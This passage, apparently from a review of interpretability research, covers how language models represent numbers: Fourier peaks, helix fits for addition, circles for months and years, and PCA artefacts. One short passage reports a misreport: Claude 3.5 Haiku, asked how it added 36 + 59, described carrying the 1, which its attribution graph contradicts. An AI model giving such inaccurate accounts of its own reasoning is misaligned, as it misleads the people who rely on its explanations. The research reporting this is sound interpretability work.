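As a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. The transformer reached 96.1 at period 2 (98 per cent accuracy), 63.5 at period 5 (71 per cent) and 85.4 at period 10 (87 per cent).

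An *LSTM*, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes stayed near chance at every period. The comparison is slightly uneven because the LSTM was smaller, at 232 million parameters, and was trained with the AdamW optimiser, while the transformer scored best with Muon, a newer optimiser. With AdamW the transformer still scored 72.1 at period 10, so the optimiser explains little of the gap. Two other recent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 69.7 and 80.1 with either optimiser.

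The within-class scatter shows what the LSTM's spectrum leaves out. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be the within-class variances in the directions where they are largest and smallest. For the direction that best separates the classes, the ratio R of between-class to within-class variance satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\lambda_{\max}}\le R\le\frac{\Phi_T}{N\lambda_{\min}}.$$

In the LSTM, $\lambda_{\max}$ was 8,569 times $\lambda_{\min}$. For ten classes, the two limits therefore differ by a factor of about 77,000, and the power at period 10 gives almost no information about where R lies between them. The measured R was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

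Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Giving the 12-layer version a residual stream like a transformer's raised κ to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. It also reduced the ratio of the two variances to 1,048. Reading one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent separable classes. Fu and colleagues don't explain why the residual stream helps.

### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and changed what it could learn from the text. In some runs, they split the text into short windows or into segments with a limited count of number tokens, and the model could not look beyond the current window or segment. In another run, they replaced the numbers in each document with a sequence of numbers from elsewhere, which preserved the order within the sequence but broke its connection with the surrounding words. Finally, they redrew every number independently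 at random, preserving only how often each one occurs overall.

| Training text | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | About 0 |

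The Fourier peaks were nearly identical in every row. The last row, where the numbers are random, is the strongest evidence in the paper. The words around 37 are then no different from the words around 38, so the model can learn only how common each number is, but it still develops the usual peaks.

The other rows show that separable classes have several sources. A model trained without two numbers ever appearing together still gets about halfway to separable classes, so the words near a number carry some of the information, and other numbers nearby add more. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use similar statistics in their theory of circular representations for months. They derive the circles from how often words occur together, not from how often each word occurs.

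When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on additions of six and nine digits, the model first trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. They suggest that separable classes help with arithmetic. They may be right, but randomizing the numbers also removes everything else a model could have learned about quantities from the text, so this comparison can't show that the classes caused the difference.

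In larger models, usable structure usually accompanies the peaks. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and κ was at least 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. Some also had separable classes at other periods: Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 at period 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 at period 7 and 92.0 at period 9. Probing only at the three familiar peaks would have missed these classes.

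### Addition, tokens and number bases

Transformers can also learn separable classes without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained some from scratch only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens each, the models developed sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers, and probes at those periods were almost perfect. With sums of at most 999, where every number is a single token, the peaks changed with the optimiser and the random start, and the probes stayed near chance. One of the two AdamW runs grokked, and the other never learned to answer unseen sums.

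Their explanation is that splitting a number into tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition. To add 482,915 and 36,207, a model has to produce the tokens 519 and 122. The last token comes from 915 + 207 = 1,122, which wraps around to 122 and carries 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, plus a possible carry. Addition with sums of at most 999 never wraps around, so it doesn't favour one modulus over another. An experiment on six-digit addition supports this explanation. A model that split numbers into groups of three digits developed the peaks and the separable classes, while a model with single tokens for most six-digit numbers developed neither.

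Periods 2, 5 and 10 are distinctive because they divide 1,000 and so give exact cosets, such as the even numbers. McCracken and colleagues saw the same preference for exact cosets in networks that added modulo 66. Wrapping around at 1,000 doesn't by itself explain these periods, because every frequency on 1,000 points wraps around correctly, and the networks that added modulo 113 worked with frequencies that varied from run to run.

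The number base determines which periods appear. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit additions in bases 10, 15 and 16. In base 10 the probes were perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 at periods 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits addition modulo 10 or 15 into smaller problems but can't split addition modulo 16 because 16 is a power of 2.

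This fits the three bases tested, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about tokens. In base 16, each output token is a sum modulo a power of 16, and whether it is even depends only on the last digits and any carry. If wrapping around were enough to favour the divisors of the modulus, period 2 should have appeared there too. The experiments establish that the familiar periods come from decimal notation, but it is less clear why base 16 produced no separable classes at all.

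### How far the criticism reaches

Fu and colleagues conclude that a Fourier peak is a weak diagnostic, because it may reflect the training text rather than anything the model does with numbers. This is a sound objection to any argument that relies on a spectrum alone, but it does little to weaken Nanda and colleagues' argument. Their examples were a random sample of all pairs, so every number was about equally common, and removing the key frequencies ruined the network's answers.

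Zhou and colleagues (2024) also removed waves from a working model. When they took out those of period ten or less from the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2-XL, its accuracy on addition fell from 99.7 to 27.1 per cent. Their evidence about the embeddings is weaker. A small GPT-2 trained on addition from random weights got 54 per cent of the answers right, and 100 per cent when it started with fixed embeddings from a pretrained model. The pretrained embeddings helped, but the peaks may not be the reason, because these embeddings differ from random ones in many other ways.

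A failed linear probe is also inconclusive. In the controlled comparison, a linear probe on the transformer predicted the remainder modulo 5 with 71 per cent accuracy, while another predicted the remainder modulo 10 with 87 per cent accuracy. A number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5, so merging the second probe's answers, with 3 and 8 counted as the same, would give the remainder modulo 5 with at least 87 per cent accuracy. The information was there, but a single linear classifier with five classes could not extract all of it.

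Kadlčík and colleagues make a similar point about exact values. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to estimate numbers from the hidden layers of language models. The estimates correlated with the true values but were often inexact, which could suggest that the models represent numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues instead probed the embeddings, with a probe that compares each one with a table of sines and cosines. In most of the models they tested, the probe identified numbers missing from its training set with almost perfect accuracy. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so its built-in sines and cosines could not have produced the result by themselves.

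Embeddings are also only a network's starting point. As long as every number has a different embedding, later layers can in principle compute its remainder, even if the remainder classes overlap badly in the embeddings. When Štefánik and colleagues probed every layer of six models for the value of a number in ordinary sentences, most of the scores below 80 per cent came from the first and last layers. For a sum a + b, the embeddings don't yet contain the relevant sines and cosines. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes to read them from a Llama model, and the probes began to succeed at around layer 15, where information about both numbers reaches the position of the answer.

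## Addition in language models: fitting a helix

Probes can read sines and cosines of a sum from a language model's later layers, but that doesn't show the answer depends on them. Zhou and colleagues tested for that dependence by ablation in GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on sums of two numbers up to 260. For each question, the logits of the single-token numbers form an ordered list, so an analyst can split what each layer adds to that list into waves.

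For 15 + 93, one layer raised the logits of all even numbers, and most layers favoured numbers near 108. The five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to single out 108. As mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 27.1 per cent without the short waves, those with periods of about ten or less. Zhou and colleagues also removed the long waves, and removed each kind from attention or the MLPs alone:

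| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

So the MLPs mainly supply the long waves, which give the rough size of the answer, and attention supplies more of the short waves, which give its remainders. The model's errors fit this split. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

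Unlike the filter that Nanda and colleagues applied to logits, this one works on a single question, because its waves run over the candidate answers rather than the inputs. For the same reason, it reveals little about how the model combines the two numbers. Any method that computes the last digit separately from the approximate size of the answer would produce similar logits. Short waves aren't essential for addition. A GPT-2-XL trained on the sums from random weights got 94.4 per cent right without any short-period peaks, though its wrong answers were often off by one.

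### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the input numbers instead. They studied three language models without training them further. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

In GPT-J, the residual stream after the first layer had Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and its first principal component rose almost linearly from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two observations. They modelled the residual stream for the number a at layer ℓ as

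$$h_\ell(a)\approx C\,B(a),\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}.$$

With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which goes around a circle while moving along a line. The full version has four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, that share one line. To fit it, the researchers reduced the residual stream at the first number's token to 100 dimensions with PCA, found the matrix C by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full space.

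They chose the period 100 partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because we write numbers in base 10. This period is the least certain part of the model. A wave of period 100 completes only one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99, so we can't tell from them whether it repeats. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space, since the first principal component jumps at 100. The peak at period 2 is uncertain too, because it appears with a list of 360 numbers and disappears with 361, so the evidence for it has to come from later tests.

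### Patching in the fitted helix

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the activation at the first number's token with the fitted vector for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of a + b. For comparison, they patched in the full activation, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine powers of a. The table gives the increase for each in GPT-J at the best layer.

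| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

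On addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the effect of the full activation and clearly beats PCA. PCA is a demanding baseline because no other nine-dimensional description keeps more of the variance. The helix must therefore keep less of the variance but more of the information the model uses to add. It also has one term fewer than it seems to, since the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. The polynomial can closely follow the line and the circle of period 100, so its poor result is mainly evidence for the short periods.

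The helix does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last result is the most informative, because the model only has to repeat a. The helix achieves just 68 per cent of the full effect on that task, so the model's representation of a number contains something that the helix leaves out.

The controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the addition result. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. When they fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the other 20 per cent, it still beat PCA. They also fitted a helix of period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, and the omitted numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

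Readable coordinates often fail tests of this kind. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six models to count identical items. A linear probe could read the count at every depth they tested, but changing the direction it read at the final token almost never changed the answer.

### The missing step in the Clock account

The patching results are good evidence that the models add with these coordinates. Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and propose that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. In their account of GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the "=" position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

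Experiments support much of this route. At some layers, a nine-term helix in a + b reproduced the effect of the activity at "=" better than 27 principal components did. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to get 80 per cent of the sums right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

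Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, though they suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities. This gap matters because Clock and Pizza also start from the same circles and end with waves in a + b, and differ only in the steps between. Any model that answers correctly also has to represent the sum somewhere before it answers. The helix in a + b worked less well in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm.

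A model might represent numbers on circles because small errors in position matter much less on a short circle, where neighbouring numbers are far apart, than on a long line. A straight line fits the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's representations of numbers very well, with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions along that line gives the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets over 80 per cent of them right.

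### Heuristics, digits and parallel paths

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already described arithmetic without a helix in two of the same models and in two versions of Llama 3. It reports that 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for accurate arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even. In this account, each rule slightly raises the logits of suitable answers, and the rules together, a "bag of heuristics", produce the right one.

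In Llama3-8B, an automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure depends on how many types the analyst allows, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that they defined the types themselves. Their ablations are stronger evidence. Removing the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which the rule applied, and by less on other questions.

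They take the model's mistakes as a sign that it has no robust algorithm, but a noisy version of Clock would make mistakes too. Good representations also don't guarantee a general procedure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), further training gave a small Llama model better representations of numbers, but its accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits than it had been trained on.

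Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed that models store each decimal digit on its own circle. They trained probes on 1,800 numbers below about 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91 per cent of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy rarely exceeded 20 per cent, and probes that used a single circle for the whole number were correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

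To test whether Llama uses the digits, researchers asked it for x + 0 and moved one digit of x to the opposite side of its circle, so that 375 should become 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. The rate of exact answers is far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance, but the model may also represent the number in other ways.

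In 2025, Anthropic reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel paths. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which trace how *features*, learned patterns of activity, influence one another and the answer. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

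The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also appeared outside explicit sums, for example in a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

### Which accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Any function of a number's last digit can be written exactly as a constant plus a few short waves, just like the list of round numbers in the previous section, so a circle for the last digit, a feature for "ends in 6" and a set of short waves can carry the same information. Anthropic's two paths also match the division between long and short waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

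Even the tens digit hardly separates the accounts. If a has tens digit t and last digit u, its place on the tens-digit circle is

$$\frac{2\pi t}{10}=\frac{2\pi a}{100}-\frac{2\pi u}{100}.$$

A number's place on the tens-digit circle is its place on the circle of period 100, turned back by at most 32°. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a wave of period 100 accounts for 97 per cent of the tens-digit circle. The digit circle puts 30 to 39 at one point and then jumps, while the helix moves smoothly. In GPT-J, 93 lies between 89 and 95, which favours the smooth version.

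The accounts make different predictions about carrying. Adding separate digits requires a carry when the last digits sum to ten or more, but adding angles on the circle of period 100 does not. GPT-J's mistakes allow a rough test, since over 70 per cent of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly ten. If the model were failing to carry, answers that are ten too small should be more common when a carry is needed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the logits vary strongly with period 10, so they are also high for the numbers ten above and ten below the answer.

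Accounts also still conflict on how the model combines the two numbers. One account is a table with a separate entry for each pair of last digits, and the other is a rotation that multiplies a few waves. The method of analysis may influence which one a researcher sees. Attribution graphs describe a model using features that are each active only occasionally, which suits a table, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to neurons.

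*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines this step more closely in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing 28 MLP neurons at layer 18 (0.2 per cent of the layer's total) reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the output of each cluster lies along the sine and cosine directions for its period.

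Individually, each of these neurons looks like a heuristic. One fires for an even number plus an odd one, and another for two even numbers. Together, they compute periodic functions. For example, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector whose direction gives the sum modulo 5. Here the bag of heuristics describes the individual neurons, and the Fourier account describes the same neurons as a group.

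This is stronger evidence for the Fourier coordinates than for Clock. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals, so it could multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. But in ordinary addition, both signals respond to both numbers, so they don't separate as neatly as the waves in the angle-addition identities. The researchers could steer the model towards a different sum by changing the waves at layer 18, but they had to make the waves ten times as large, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

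### A retest of the shape

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the activity at "=" during addition and multiplication in the three models where Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They compared six shapes with a smooth cubic curve. In all 338 comparisons with strong support for one shape, that shape was either a torus or a *ribbon*, a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number. They regard this as a refinement of the helix. However, none of the six shapes has more than two periods, so they did not test the helix with four circles.

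They also tested whether a shape belongs to the quantity being studied or to a related one. After removing the directions for related quantities, they refitted the shapes and called a shape *inherited* if the evidence for it didn't increase. By this rule, 81 per cent of 1,330 cases were inherited. Some of these results follow from the arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7, so removing the directions for that product also removes those for the digit.

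Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all the tests, which required that a quantity be readable, have a well-supported shape of its own, and affect the output through that shape. Shapes inherited from another quantity affected the output about as often as the others, so a model can depend on a shape that the analyst has attributed to the wrong quantity.

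## Months and years: circles that come from the data

Days of the week and months of the year are cyclic, so a circle is an obvious shape to look for in a language model's representation of them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and showed that moving a point around the circle changes a model's answers about dates. Later researchers traced the circles to the statistics of ordinary text, and found that at least one model adds months by a different method.

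### Finding the circles and moving points on them

Engels and colleagues searched without specifying days or months in advance. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list learned in training. A single direction can't describe a circle, and training penalises using several directions at once. Engels and colleagues argue that an autoencoder will therefore learn many similar directions spread around the circle. They grouped the directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the result.

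Researchers ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how hard each was to split into simpler parts. The groups for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. In each, the second and third principal components showed a circle in calendar order, while the first corresponded to how strongly the group was active. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

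The researchers then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, although it also has the circles.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the day or month token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They moved the point to the position of another day, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about that day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

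The fit is weak evidence that the days form a circle, because a linear map from seven random points in five dimensions can capture, on average, five-sixths of the variance of a perfect circle. A better test used the plane that the autoencoder had found without labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in that plane put the intended answer's logit 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the map fitted to five components. When the researchers applied both layer-8 maps at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the other map had almost no effect.

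### Why co-occurrence produces waves

Karkada and colleagues explain the circles with a theory of *word embeddings* such as GloVe's, which depend only on how often words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word i. The relevant quantity is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that the embeddings consist of the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's size.

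The theory assumes that for two months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between them. Call this value m(d) for an interval of d months, counted around the calendar. Each row of the month table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called *circulant*. Multiplying it by a wave $v_j=\omega^j$, where $\omega^{12}=1$, gives

$$(Mv)_i=\sum_j m(j-i)\,\omega^j=\omega^i\sum_d m(d)\,\omega^d.$$

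The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so every whole-number wave is an eigenvector, as it was for the shift matrices of modular addition. Since m(d) is the same forwards and backwards, the eigenvalue of frequency k is

$$\lambda_k=\sum_d m(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}.$$

The cosine and sine of one frequency share this eigenvalue, so they have the same scale and together form a circle. PCA subtracts the average embedding first, which removes only the constant wave.

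Four seasons are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two mentions of the same season occur together three times as often as chance predicts, neighbouring seasons 1.5 times as often, and opposite seasons 1.22 times as often. The entries of M are then 1, 0.4 and 0.2:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.2&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.2\\0.2&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.2&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying M by the cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The sine (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.4. Scaling each wave to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embeddings:

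| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

The first two components place the seasons evenly around a circle. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The real month embeddings also have this saddle shape.

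The circle stands out because words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant ones, which makes the slowest wave dominate. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, M falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between the two times. Symmetry alone would not be enough, because if neighbouring and opposite seasons both had the value 0.3, all three eigenvalues would be 0.7, and PCA could return any other axes instead of the waves.

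### Years on a line with ends

Years don't wrap around, so their table is constant along each diagonal but is not circulant. For an exponential fall-off, exp(−|Δx|/σ), where Δx is the interval between two years on a scale from −1 to 1, Karkada and colleagues prove that the components are still sinusoids. However, the ends of the line now determine the frequencies, which are no longer whole numbers. The first component makes between half a cycle and one cycle from the earliest year to the latest, and the second between one cycle and one and a half. A component that varies as a sine or cosine of kx has amplitude

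$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}},$$

so faster waves are smaller. The first two components draw an open loop, and the later ones add ripples to it. The theory predicts similar ripples for other quantities on an open line, possibly including a count of characters in a line of text.

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings for 25,000 words on English Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the word counts, so they didn't fit the predicted curves to the embeddings. The predictions closely matched the shapes for months and for the years 1700 to 2020, in both the word embeddings and the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B, but generally did not give the right overall scale.

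The word embedding for "May" is out of place because "May" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, this distortion faded over the layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. Gemma also represents 1735 and 1835 similarly because it reads years digit by digit.

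### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all such sentences, but they actually set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and recomputed the word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, again without May, still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted values.

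Other words carry the same information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The season example shows why the deletion matters so little. Suppose each season has 100 other words that follow the same pattern as its name. In the eigenvector equation, each season's coordinate is a weighted sum over 404 words, so deleting the entries between season names removes only four terms. The extra words make the eigenvalues of the waves 101 times as large, while the deleted block is no larger than before. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, but a smaller one keeps only the strongest patterns.

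Unlike the experiments on number tokens, this one changed word embeddings, not a language model's training text.

### Sinusoids from smooth data

The mathematics that explains the year curve can also mislead analysts. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can produce sinusoids from data in which nothing oscillates. A commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that smoothness in time or space is enough to produce them. In smooth data, the similarity between two moments depends mainly on the gap between them, just as M depends mainly on the gap between two years.

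In a long random walk in many dimensions, each point is the previous point plus a random step. Nothing in the walk repeats, yet its principal components are cosines that make half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. The first three account for about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. The predicted curve for years has the same shape when σ is large, so its ripples are not evidence that a model treats history as cyclic.

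Slight shifts have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but at slightly different times. That derivation writes the response of neuron i, with strength $a_i$ and shift $\tau_i$, as

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

One PCA component would describe all the neurons if their bumps weren't shifted relative to one another. The shifts add a second component shaped like the slope of the bump, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Larger shifts add components shaped like higher derivatives, which change sign more often and look like faster waves.

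In phantom oscillations, each component has a different frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance. The months only partly fit this pattern, because their main components are a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. December also lies next to January, whereas smoothness along a list with two ends would not join the ends.

A helix is harder to judge. The formulas for the random walk imply that its first three components trace one full turn of a rough helix over the middle two-thirds of the walk. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) studied a network that predicted properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, each of which had its own embedding. They found a helix in the first three principal components of these embeddings, so they had to show that it was more than a product of PCA.

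They gave two replies to Shinn's objection. A few principal components preserved most of the network's accuracy, and the embeddings contained patterns that noise would not produce, such as the separation of even and odd proton numbers. The first reply is weak because phantom components also hold most of the variance, and removing them would reduce accuracy too. The second is better because smoothness can't explain a difference between neighbouring numbers, and real nuclei are more stable when their protons and neutrons form pairs. But it supports the even–odd pattern more than the helix.

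Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its shape. Stretching it shifted the predicted *binding energy*, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart, by a roughly constant amount relative to the number of particles. Widening it sharpened the arc that the predictions follow as the number of protons or neutrons changes. These effects resemble two terms of the standard physics formula for binding energy. The fit covered only nuclei with 40 to 120 neutrons and 25 to 80 protons. The helix seems to make only about one turn in that range, so a smooth, non-periodic curve could look much the same.

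The most useful control was comparing tasks. The helix appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy. If it were a general side effect of PCA, it should also have appeared with other smooth quantities. The task doesn't require a helix, however, since a network trained without weight decay reached comparable accuracy while arranging the numbers along a different continuous curve. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours a curve around zero because it keeps the embeddings small.

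### Adding months without rotating the month circle

Language models contain the Fourier coordinates of months, but so do word embeddings, which don't answer questions about dates. A circle can therefore come from the training text alone, and finding out how a model uses the circle takes a separate test.

One such test concerns the gaps between the points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

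Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model was also less sensitive to small changes near the seven days than between them. The researchers conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states. The analysts added the curve between them. The researchers point out that concepts which vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

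*Arithmetic in the Wild* tests how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway around a circle of 12.

The evidence comes from activation patching at layer 18, restricted to a few directions that carry the result. Copying activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and across such sums the patched model was about as accurate as it normally is on months. Copying from month questions into ordinary additions produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The patched model also gave different numbers for month questions with sums of 3 and 15. Both sums lead to March, so a rotation around a circle of 12 would have erased the difference between them.

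The circle for the answer month could be read reliably at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The neurons that matter for month questions are among the 28 addition neurons described earlier, whose periods are decimal.

These results are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues. Moving a point on the input circle changes the month used in the calculation, and therefore the answer, even if the model then converts the month to a number. The new experiments cover one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may still add on the month circle. In the model tested, the addition matches the Fourier basis for decimal numbers, and the period of 12 is found in the representations of the input and output months.

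## Character counting in a production model

Many quantities in a language model have neither a known cycle, as months do, nor a group that supplies a basis, as modular addition does. One is the number of characters in the current line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku needs to track when it continues fixed-width text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the model, worked out much of how it does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025).

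### The task

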